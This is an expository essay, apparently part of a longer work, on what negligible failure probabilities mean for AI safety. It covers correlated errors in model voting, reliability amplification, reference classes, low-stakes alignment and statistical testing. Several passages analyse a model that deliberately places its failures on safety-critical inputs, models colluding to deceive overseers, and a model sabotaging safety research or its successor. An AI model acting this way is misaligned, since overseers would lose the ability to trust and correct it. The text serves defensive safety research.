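The bound does not cover inputs from a different distribution, such as those an attacker picks. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), from the notes of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, describes one defence, which Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2020, that lets the system decline to answer. For each new input, the defence looks for two rules in H that fit all the training examples but disagree on that input. If it finds such a pair, it abstains. Otherwise, all the rules that fit the examples agree, and it gives their answer.

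In the realizable case, the rules that fit the examples include one that is always right. So when all the fitting rules agree, their answer is correct, wherever the input came from. An attacker can make the system abstain but cannot make it answer wrongly. This guarantee is much better than the original if a person can take over when the system abstains, but it helps less if the system has to act immediately.

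However, the abstention rate on ordinary inputs still shrinks only inverse-polynomially with the number of examples. The theorem in the notes requires a number of examples polynomial in d/δ, where d is the VC dimension of H and δ is used for both the abstention rate and the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

The abstention rate may be higher than that. The proof sketch in the notes compares the fitting rules two at a time, but the system can abstain often even when every pair rarely disagrees. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, all of them safe, and H contains the rule "always safe" and, for each input, a rule that calls only that input harmful. After 1,000 examples, any two rules that still fit disagree on at most two of the million inputs. But for each of the roughly 999,000 unseen inputs, some pair disagrees, so the system abstains on almost everything. *Consensus Sampling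 for Safer Generative AI* extends abstention to several models that generate text, with guarantees that depend on how much the safe models' outputs overlap.

### When the system chooses where it fails

Even a small ε may offer little protection if the failures occur on inputs where they do serious harm. Standard learning theory treats failures as randomly scattered over the inputs. UK AISI warns in its research agenda that the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls where its failures occur. Such a model can still satisfy the bound on ε, which limits only the share of inputs on which it fails.

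Suppose an AI system handles a million requests, of which a thousand involve safety-critical code. At ε = 10^-3, it may fail on a thousand requests. If the failures are random, about one of them affects the critical code. If the system can recognise the critical requests and deliberately fail on them, it could fail on all thousand while remaining 99.9% reliable on average. In general, if a share s of inputs is critical, the failure rate on those inputs can be as high as ε/s. To keep that rate to at most 10^-3 in the worst case, the developers in this example would need ε = 10^-6, and therefore a thousand times as many examples.

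Developers could instead draw examples only from critical requests and apply the bound to those. This works if they can identify the critical requests beforehand and the system cannot identify a smaller group that matters more. A system that can predict the consequences of its actions better than its developers can might be able to identify such a group.

Two ideas on UK AISI's list of open problems directly address where errors fall. The first, "unexploitable search", would force a model to choose at random among acceptable solutions, so that it cannot pick the one that best serves a hidden aim. The second concerns human judges. In a reply to a comment on the agenda, the team describes assuming that people are wrong on an unknown fraction ε of questions, and testing whether the final answer would change for some choice of which questions those are. If it would, the protocol reports that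 it is uncertain. This allows for the worst placement of the errors but leaves more questions unanswered.

### Reliability amplification

If training leaves an error that is too large, developers could try to reduce it by combining several copies of the system. Paul Christiano proposed a scheme for this in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. He needed it because he also wanted to build strong agents out of many calls to weaker ones, which raises the chance of failure. If an agent makes ten calls that each go wrong with probability 1%, and one bad call spoils the result, it fails almost 10% of the time.

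The scheme runs three copies of an agent, each of which behaves badly with a small probability ε. The copies discuss the problem, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Of three copies, two or more are bad with probability about 3ε², which is small enough to accept. If only one is bad, the result depends on whether the two good copies can recognise good proposals. If they always can, the error falls from ε to about 3ε². An initial error of 1% falls to about 3 in 10,000 with three copies, and to about 3 in 10 million if the scheme is applied again to three such groups. After r rounds the scheme uses n = 3^r copies, and the error is roughly (3ε)^(n^0.63)/3. For any ε below one third, this is negligible as a function of n.

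If the good copies are only slightly better than chance at recognising good proposals, each round may cut the error by only a constant factor. If each round halves the error, going from 1% to below one in a million takes 14 rounds and about 4.8 million copies. With n copies, the error then shrinks only like n^-0.63, which is inverse-polynomial. Whether the scheme gives negligible error thus depends on how well good copies can recognise one another's work.

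Christiano pointed out several ways in which this is harder than ordinary redundant computing, where a computer runs a calculation three times and takes the majority result:

- A calculation has one right answer, but a task may have many. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies cannot agree on which good answer to support, the error cannot fall below 1%.
- The copies must have similar abilities. At least one of the three is bad with probability of about 3ε, and if it is much more capable than the others, it can steer them towards a failure they do not notice.
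- A plan may take many steps. If the copies vote anew at every step, they have to share one plan, or else they depend on whichever copy thought of the first step.
- Discussion takes time that each copy would otherwise spend on the task.

The scheme also assumes that each copy has only a small chance of failing on any given input.

### Votes and shared errors

That assumption suits the randomised algorithms for which majority voting worked so well, because their errors come from fresh coin tosses. A trained model with an error of 10% may be more like a human judge, always right on most questions and always wrong on some.

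Suppose voters are wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another. A majority of three is then wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of 21 about 1.4 times in a million. Now suppose that all the voters share 1% of their errors, so they are all wrong together on one question in a thousand. As more voters are added, the total error levels off near 10^-3, as it does when human judges share a false belief. With nine voters, shared errors already cause more wrong majorities than independent ones.

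Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate such a floor for partly shared errors. In their model, each voter's judgement is the sum of a random part common to all voters and a random part of its own, and ρ is the resulting correlation between voters. Even with infinitely many voters, a majority is wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is the accuracy of one voter and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They measured the correlation on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which checked facts, code and mathematical solutions and judged whether answers were true. For openly available models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. At that correlation, voters who are 80% accurate have a floor of about 14%, compared with 20% for a single voter. A floor of one in a million at the same accuracy would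 require a ρ of about 0.03.

An overseer who fears a catastrophe would probably require unanimous approval instead of a majority. This avoids the floor, but correlation makes the failure probability shrink more slowly. Suppose each judge wrongly approves a harmful action half the time. If the judges are independent, all n approve it with probability 2^-n. In Li and Hai's model with ρ = 0.5, a judge approves when the common part and its own part sum to less than zero, so all n approve when the negative of the common part exceeds every judge's own part. These n+1 values are independent draws from the same distribution, so the negative of the common part is the largest with probability 1/(n+1). For 40 judges, the chance of a wrong approval is 2.4%, compared with 9 × 10^-13 under independence.

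For other correlations, ignoring slowly changing factors, the error shrinks like n^(−(1−ρ)/ρ), which is about n^(−0.67) at ρ = 0.6. The shared component makes the error inverse-polynomial instead of exponentially small. Each additional judge can also increase the number of harmless actions that are vetoed.

### Programs written independently

The same problem arises in N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system acts on the majority output. By 1986, the method was already in use or planned for aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors. That year, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the method's main assumption, that the versions fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether radar signals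 justify launching an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before it went on to a million more.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about a hundred standard deviations more than expected. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one had forgotten that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the common faults in the researchers' first analysis all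 involved programs from both universities.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They also warned that their result might not extend to other programs. A later analysis of the faults by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent correlated failures.

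In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the next million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, their programs computed the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

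Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 per million tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419. If three programs each failed independently on 419 tests in a million, their majority would be wrong about once in two million tests. In the groups that failed, at least two programs shared nearly all their failures, so voting corrected almost none of them. The average fell because most groups did not contain two such programs.

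Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any error from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the reliability life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify the claim that a particular set of programs fails independently.

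### Correlated errors among language models

The same pattern appears when language models act as judges. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the judges had made their errors independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

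Kohli expresses the result as an effective number of votes, k/(1 + (k−1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.39, nine judges count as 2.2 independent ones, and an infinite number would count as 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when given the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about once in ten thousand. Some of these errors may be open to dispute, since the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and a third of the items came from those on which the annotators disagreed most. But the effective number of votes was almost the same on a different kind of task, picking the better of two responses.

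Models also make shared mistakes in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, so adding a few people to a panel of models may help more than adding many more models.

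Sampling one model repeatedly is the easiest way to get more voters, but it reduces error the least. In the study by Li and Hai, repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three was hardly better than one sample. Using different companies' models helps, but perhaps less as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even across companies and architectures. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a vote will correct a smaller share of them.

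None of these studies measured catastrophic failures, and their correlations are not directly comparable because each study defines correlation differently. They do show that using models from different companies is not enough to make errors independent. The models also had no reason to coordinate. If models coordinated to deceive an overseer, they could fail together more often than a correlation measured on ordinary questions would suggest.

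### Shared failure modes across safety techniques

Developers can also combine different kinds of protection, on the theory that one will work where another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit depends on the techniques failing independently. Ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together with probability 10^-10 if their failures are independent, but with probability 0.1 if they always fail in the same situations.

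Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, to see how much the techniques' weaknesses overlap. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour, collusion between AI systems, and tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. They found that learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one share nearly all their weaknesses. These three techniques fit easily into current training methods, but by this analysis, using all three gives a developer little more protection than using one.

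Other combinations looked better, such as debate with representation engineering. Debate is vulnerable to collusion and to tasks that are hard to check, but should be able to expose a model that fakes good behaviour. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, has roughly the opposite strengths. Both can still fail if good behaviour in training generalises in a dangerous way, a weakness that Dung and Mai attribute to every technique on their list except Scientist AI. Scientist AI systems would probably be less capable, though, so companies might not use them.

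Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on argument rather than experiments, and it records only whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely the condition is. But it does identify that likelihood as the number a safety case would need. If some condition has a 1% chance of occurring and defeats all ten techniques, the total risk is at least 1%, however rarely the techniques fail otherwise. Adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would not reduce this 1%. Adding one that works half the time under that condition would cut it to 0.5%, even if that technique were the least reliable of the eleven in ordinary use.

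## What a failure probability means for one system that can fail only once

A 1% chance that some condition defeats every safety technique is hard to interpret for a single system. Once developers have trained and deployed the system, the condition either holds or does not, and nobody can rerun history to measure how often it holds. The same difficulty arises for any safety definition that requires a negligible probability of failure. Such a definition describes what happens as the security parameter λ grows, but a deployed system has one value of λ. The definition also refers to a probability, but it is unclear what remains random after training.

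### Changing finitely many values

Let f(λ) be the probability that a system built with security parameter λ causes a catastrophe, and assume that f is negligible. A developer deploys the system with λ = 1000. Let g(λ) equal 1 at λ = 1000 and f(λ) everywhere else. Whether a function is negligible depends only on its values for sufficiently large λ, so g is negligible too, even though the deployed system is certain to fail if g is its failure probability. The same argument works for any finite set of values, so if people only ever build finitely many AI systems, every one of them could fail without contradicting a proof that the failure probability is negligible.

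Conversely, a function that equals 2^-λ up to λ = 10^9 and 1/2 beyond that is not negligible, but every system with λ between 100 and 10^9 would be extremely safe.

The same recipe produces the system at every λ, so a jump at exactly the deployed value may be an unlikely coincidence. This argument relies on evidence from neighbouring systems, such as those at 900 and 1100, rather than on the limit, and it assumes that behaviour changes smoothly between them. That assumption is doubtful for neural networks. In the comparison of 13 models described earlier, the link between size and emergent misalignment was due mainly to models with more than 200 billion weights.

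This part of the objection applies to limits, not to probabilities as such. If a proof shows that f(λ) is at most 2^40·2^-λ for every λ, the developer can set λ = 1000 and get a bound of 2^-960. Cryptographers do this when they choose key lengths.

Fixing λ also makes the phrase "efficient adversary" meaningless. An adversary that faces only one system has only one running time, and any single number is below some polynomial. Even trying all 128-bit keys takes a constant number of steps, 2^128. The adversary's program could also contain the answer. This doesn't help it guess a key, because the honest party draws the key at random and the program has to work without knowing the result. A trained AI system already exists, so a definition has to specify what, if anything, is still random.

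### What is still random after training

A definition's probability space consists of the things it treats as random and their probabilities. The same system can have very different failure probabilities under different probability spaces.

Suppose a developer trains an AI system to run a chemical plant for a year. One training run in five produces a system that will release toxic gas as soon as it controls the valves. The other runs produce good systems, which work perfectly as long as the sensors do, but open the wrong valve and release the gas if two particular sensors fail within the same second. The chance of such a double failure during the year is one in a million. This developer has one of the good systems, but does not know it.

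| What varies at random | What stays the same | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from working sensors | The weights, and the assumption that sensors work | 0 |
| Sensor faults during the year | The weights | 10^-6 |
| Training seeds | The training recipe | About 0.2 |
| Which kind of system this is, as far as the developer knows | The developer's evidence | About 0.2, until more evidence arrives |

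All four figures are correct, but they justify different conclusions.

Training seeds are the random numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the data. A probability over seeds describes the recipe, so a regulator can use it to decide whether to allow the recipe. LawZero's bound for its predictor is of this kind. But the figure would still be 0.2 if this developer's run had produced a bad system. It also doesn't show how failures cluster. If a million plants run copies of one system, the expected number of catastrophes is 200,000, but either all the plants have the bad system or none do. A developer who uses the recipe for ten independent generations of systems has an 89% chance of producing at least one bad one. And if a developer trains several systems and deploys the one that scores best in tests, that system is no longer a random draw from the recipe.

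A probability over deployment inputs describes how often the system fails in ordinary operation. It predicts average performance as long as future inputs resemble past ones. In the example, it is zero only because the inputs exclude broken sensors. A low probability also gives little protection when an attacker, or the system itself, can choose when the system fails.

Chance events in the environment include hardware faults, flipped bits, and the random numbers that many language models use to select each word. Engineers use this kind of probability when they calculate how often a machine's parts will fail. It describes the actual system, because the weights stay the same. But calculating it requires knowing how those weights respond to each event, so the developer in the example cannot arrive at 10^-6 without first establishing that the system is one of the good ones.

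The decision to deploy depends on the developer's own uncertainty. Suppose an inspection always passes good systems and passes bad ones a tenth of the time. If the system passes, the developer's probability that it is bad drops from 20% to 2.4%, while the other three figures in the table stay the same. This probability depends on the developer's evidence as well as on the system, so someone with different evidence can reasonably reach a different number.

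An overseer can also create new randomness after training. In the protocol for telling two graphs apart, the error of 2^-40 comes entirely from the overseer's own coin tosses. The bound holds for every possible prover, so it holds for whatever system training produced, without requiring a probability distribution over systems. Among the choices considered here, this randomness is the most similar to that of a secret key. However, the bound covers only failures that a random check can expose before they do harm. It would not cover a system that passes every check and then opens the wrong valve when two sensors break.

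### Collisions that exist but nobody knows

Cryptographers face a version of this puzzle with hash functions. A hash function turns a string of almost any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-1, once a US government standard, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Software often compares fingerprints instead of whole files, so an attacker who finds a collision (two different strings with the same fingerprint) may be able to swap one file for another without anyone noticing.

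Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that no fixed hash function can satisfy the obvious definition of security. There are 2^161 − 1 strings of at most 160 bits but only 2^160 fingerprints, so collisions must exist. A short, fast program that prints a collision must therefore also exist, since the program can contain one. When people call a hash function collision-resistant, they mean that nobody knows such a program. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains the security of the newer hash function SHA-512 in the same way, and notes that this is hard to express in mathematical notation.

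SHA-1 shows what difference knowledge makes. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first collision for the full function, which had not changed since its release more than twenty years earlier.

A trained model has the same problem. If some input would make it cause a catastrophe, a short program can print that input, so the claim that no efficient adversary can find one is false. If there is no such input, the claim is trivially true. The best adversary therefore succeeds with probability one or zero. Cryptographers repair the definition for hash functions in two ways.

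The traditional repair uses a family of hash functions, each with its own key. Someone publishes a randomly chosen key, and the collision-finding program receives it as input. A short program cannot contain collisions for all the keys, so its chance of success can be small. Rogaway thinks this describes practice poorly. SHA-1's starting constant could be called a key, but it does not look random, and NIST never claimed to have chosen it at random. A method for finding collisions with this constant would probably work with other constants too.

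This repair suits neural networks better than SHA-1 in one respect, because developers draw the initial weights at random. A keyed definition for AI could require that an attacker who receives the trained weights and a thousand hours of computing time finds a catastrophic input with probability at most δ. That requirement is meaningful for outside attackers, though δ is still an average over training seeds. It works less well when the system itself is the adversary, because the random draw then helps to create the adversary, whereas in the hash function definition the adversary's program exists before the key. The repair carries over better to an overseer's random checks than to the model, because training has already fixed the system when the overseer tosses the coins.

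Rogaway prefers the other repair, proving an explicit reduction. His main example is a signature scheme that signs a message's fingerprint, computed by a hash function, instead of the whole message. Suppose an attacker can forge signatures with probability p. The proof gives two procedures that use the attacker's method and take only slightly longer. One forges signatures in the underlying scheme, and the other finds collisions in the hash function. Their success probabilities add up to at least p, so if p is 1%, at least one of them succeeds with probability 0.5% or more.

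The theorem holds for a fixed hash function, even though collisions exist. It shows that anyone who knew how to forge these signatures would also know how to break one of the two components. Rogaway gives a similar example with factoring. If a reduction turns forgeries into factors of huge numbers, and nobody learns to factor such numbers for another hundred years, the signatures are safe for that long.

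Rogaway also shows that an asymptotic definition doesn't need keys. The length of the fingerprint becomes the security parameter, and a single program has to find collisions at every length. A finite program can't contain infinitely many collisions, but it can contain one for each length up to a million. The finite-change argument then applies again, because the definition allows collisions at every length anyone uses. He works mainly with explicit numbers and thinks a security parameter would only take the theory further from real hash functions.

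A reduction is useful for a single trained model because it needs no randomness in the model. Suppose the valves in the chemical plant open only when they receive a command signed by a human operator. A proof could show how to turn any method of opening them without the operator's signature into a method of forging signatures, and it would hold whatever the model's weights were. It would not cover a model that persuades the operator to sign. To cover that case, the proof would have to connect harmful persuasion to some problem that people have long tried and failed to solve, and nobody has proposed a convincing candidate.

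Human ignorance also offers less protection against an AI system's failures than against collisions. A collision does no harm until somebody finds it, but two sensors can break in the same second even if nobody is trying to make the plant fail. An advanced system may also have abilities that no human has. Rogaway's strongest kind of reduction applies even to someone who owns a device that works by unknown means. If an AI system could defeat the signed commands, its owner would have a device for forging signatures. The ability to forge them would be astonishing in a system with human abilities, but less so in one far better than people at mathematics.

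### Probability for a single case

Philosophers have long disputed what it means to assign a probability to a single event. If a probability is a frequency, it is the frequency within a group of similar cases, called a reference class. A single case belongs to many reference classes, and the frequency may differ between them.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosophical literature. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, 10 paid for admission. Ten of the 1,000 are former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if we treat him as a member of the crowd, 10% as a former boy scout and 33% as a Canadian.

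In this puzzle, combining the counts settles the question. Only ten people paid, but they included nine scouts and two Canadians, so at least one of them was both. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so he must have paid. None of the three reference classes gives that answer. We get it by combining the facts about Alfred. Similarly, direct evidence about how a particular model works could outweigh failure rates from other models.

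Such facts are rarely available for AI systems. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than its predecessor in UK AISI's simulation but committed fewer serious violations in OpenAI's simulated coding work. A company that wants to use Astra for something new has to decide which of these settings, if either, resembles its intended use.

The propensity reading is meant to avoid reference classes by treating probability as a physical tendency of a particular set-up, such as a radioactive atom's tendency to decay within an hour. This reading suits the sensor faults in the chemical plant. But if a system's response is fully determined by its weights and inputs, and those are already fixed, its propensity to fail is 0 or 1.

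On the credence reading, a probability is a degree of belief, which a person can have about a single event. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that switching to another reading does not solve the reference class problem. If credences only have to be consistent, it is unclear why anyone should rely on them. If evidence has to constrain them, somebody has to decide which evidence counts, and the problem returns. Hájek proposes treating probability as conditional from the start, so "the probability of failure" is incomplete until one states the condition. This suits the chemical plant example, where each row of the table assumes something different. He concedes that his proposal leaves open which condition to use when making a decision. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that replacing propensities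 with credences is no solution, and that the real task is to work out which objective considerations should constrain our credences.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is easier with many predictions. Suppose two models predict failures for 10,000 deployments, and on 2,000 of them one model predicts a 5% failure rate and the other 1%. That means 100 predicted failures versus 20, so the actual number will be strong evidence against at least one of the models. Two models that fit the data equally well therefore cannot keep giving substantially different predictions for a large share of cases. But this does not help when two experts give a single system failure probabilities of 0.2 and 10^-6. The method also ignores differences smaller than a chosen tolerance, so with a tolerance of 1% it would not distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

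Cournot's principle connects probability to single events more directly. Under this principle, we can be practically certain that an event will not happen on a given occasion if we singled it out in advance and its probability is extremely small. If it happens anyway, we should reject the theory that gave it that probability. On this view, we learn more about a single system from a very small failure probability than from a moderate one. A failure probability of 0.2 is compatible with either outcome, while 10^-12 amounts to a prediction that the system will not fail.

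The event must be singled out in advance, because every draw of a 128-bit key produces a string that had probability 2^-128. How small the probability must be also depends on the number of occasions. The mathematician Émile Borel suggested ignoring probabilities below 10^-6 in an individual's life, but only those below 10^-15 when considering all of humanity. A negligible function eventually falls below any such threshold as the security parameter grows, but Cournot's principle needs a number for the system in question. A one-shot catastrophe also makes the theory hard to test, because the event that would refute it is the catastrophe everybody wants to avoid.

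### One critical try or many

How much this matters depends on whether people would get a second chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people have to align AI correctly on the "first critical try", meaning the first time a system operates at a level of intelligence where misalignment would kill everyone. Developers can see many failures before then, but only in systems too weak to be lethal. Whatever they learn from those failures has to carry over to conditions they could not safely test.

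On this view, only the failure probability of the first dangerously capable system matters. Knowing that the error is negligible in the limit does not help, because this system has one fixed value of λ. Averages over many training runs help little if only one run counts. Developers would need an explicit bound that covers the system's whole period of operation, and good reason to believe the assumptions behind that bound.

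Others expect many failures to be survivable and think developers will learn from them, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. They doubt that any single new model will gain a decisive advantage, since models are expensive to build and have so far improved gradually. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use a model they already trust to help supervise the next. They can also rehearse the critical try by putting a model in a realistic simulation with planted opportunities to seize power.

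Each of these arguments has a weak point. A rehearsal is informative only if the model cannot tell it from reality. Passing trust from one generation to the next is another case of nested oversight. If each of fifty steps independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 61%. A misaligned model also may not need a decisive advantage, because if people use it for safety research or to design its successor, it could sabotage the work so that the successor shares its goals. People might then see no failure to learn from until a much more capable model acts.

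The two sides also disagree about whether the gap between generations is growing. As with the overseer's lead in Elo points, the answer depends partly on the unit of measurement. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, while ratings based on how often one model beats another have risen roughly linearly. Neither unit directly measures how hard it is for one generation to supervise the next.

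If most failures are survivable, an inverse-polynomial error may be good enough, because developers can measure it from observed failures and reduce it. But "most" has to mean nearly all. If each serious failure has a 1% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible failure in a hundred is 63%. Even if developers learn quickly enough to have only twenty serious failures, the chance is 18%. The optimistic view therefore also requires a very small probability, but only for irreversible failures.

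### Low stakes and high stakes

In his 2021 post *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. For this to hold, developers must be able to collect new data and retrain the system before bad decisions add up to something irreversible.

Formally, the goal is for the system's total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most a constant times ρ·k·√T. Here T is the number of decisions the system makes, ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause, assuming the system behaves well afterwards, and k is the delay, measured in decisions, before retraining can take a decision into account.

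Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1,000 and the delay is 100 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the bound on total loss over a million decisions is $100 million, or $100 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, it is $10 per decision. The average loss shrinks like 1/√T, which is inverse-polynomial, and that is enough in a low-stakes setting. But if a single decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would equal the total value at stake, and the bound would allow all of it to be lost on the first decision.

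Christiano argues for the bound by starting with a system that makes every decision well and replacing its decisions, one at a time, with the real system's. The total loss is the sum of the losses from these replacements. Goldwasser and Micali changed a message one bit at a time for a similar purpose. Learning theory bounds the total loss if the overseer can score decisions correctly and the training problem is convex. For neural networks, Christiano relies on heuristic reasons to expect a similar result.

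Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, things can get worse one small step at a time. In a later comment on the post, one reader argues that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem. Even if that is right, it does not address how to handle catastrophes, the other half of Christiano's division.

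*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to argue to rely on low stakes. In its example, an AI agent does research in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Debate training is supposed to bring the agent's error rate below ε, and continued training during deployment is supposed to keep it there. The developer also has to show that sabotaging the research would take at least Z bad actions, and that the agent cannot take that many in one period.

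The last step depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per period with an average error rate of one in a thousand, and sabotage requires 50 errors in one period. If errors are independent, the probability of 50 or more in a period is about 2 × 10^-19. But an agent that makes no errors in four periods out of five and 50 in the fifth has the same average error rate, and its probability of successful sabotage is 0.2 per period. Buhl and colleagues assume that the remaining errors are as harmful as possible, so their argument needs more than a bound on the long-run average. They need to limit the errors within each period and prevent coordination between periods. They note that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, since they would reason alike.

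They doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will be low-stakes. If a few actions can cause a catastrophe, a small ε no longer rules it out, and retraining comes too late. One of their ideas for high-stakes settings is to have the system propose many candidate actions, then use debate and retraining on these before it carries any out, so that some mistakes can still be corrected. They also hope that human judges make fewer errors on the most serious questions, but they are far from confident that either idea will work.

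A safety definition could follow Christiano's division and allow an inverse-polynomial error on low-stakes decisions but require a far smaller one wherever a failure would be irreversible. For a system that makes a billion high-stakes decisions, an average risk of 10^-15 per decision would keep the total risk below one in a million. A person or system would also have to sort the decisions correctly. Any irreversible decision placed in the low-stakes group would have only the weaker protection, so these sorting errors would have to be about as rare as the catastrophes.

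## How to check a claim of very small failure probability

A limit of 10^-15 per decision helps only if somebody can check that a system meets it. Developers can test the system, estimate its failure rate without waiting for it to fail, or prove an upper bound on that rate. When the claimed probability is this small, the possibility that the method is wrong usually matters more than the number it produces.

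### Counting failure-free trials

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1−p)^n, or about e^(−np). This drops to 5% when np is about 3. Testers who see no failures in n trials can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if p were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty runs of n trials would have no failures. It is not the probability that p is below the bound, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

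*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public collections of prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand would give no harmful answers to a set of 313 prompts 73% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets it reviews has 2,100.

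Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to have a probability of no more than about 10^-9 per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying nonstop. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a software update might mean starting again. For an AI system with a failure limit of 10^-15 per decision, testers would need 3 × 10^15 failure-free trials, which would take 95 years at a million trials per second.

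Butler and Finelli (1993) examined possible shortcuts for establishing the reliability of life-critical software. One is to extrapolate from the time between failures, which lengthens as programmers fix faults. But the remaining faults cause failures so rarely that observing enough of them takes about as long as direct testing. Another is to combine several moderately reliable programs, but as discussed earlier, no feasible experiment can confirm that they fail independently at this level of reliability.

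*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 result that uses component tests to bound a system's failure probability without assuming that the components fail independently. If a system fails only when two channels fail together, and each channel has passed a million tests, multiplying their separate bounds gives 9 × 10^-12, but this assumes independence. Without that assumption, the conservative bound is 3 divided by the total number of tests, or 1.5 × 10^-6, which is only half the bound for a single channel.

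### Adding prior evidence

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If testers start with no particular opinion about the failure rate and then see t hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another s hours is about t/(t+s). The system therefore has about a 1 in 2 chance of surviving another t hours and about a 1 in 11 chance of surviving another 10t hours.

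Much stronger confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a simple design or a proof. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the testers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and those probabilities are hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, requires the testers to commit to only one or two beliefs. It then finds the worst distribution of failure rates consistent with those beliefs.

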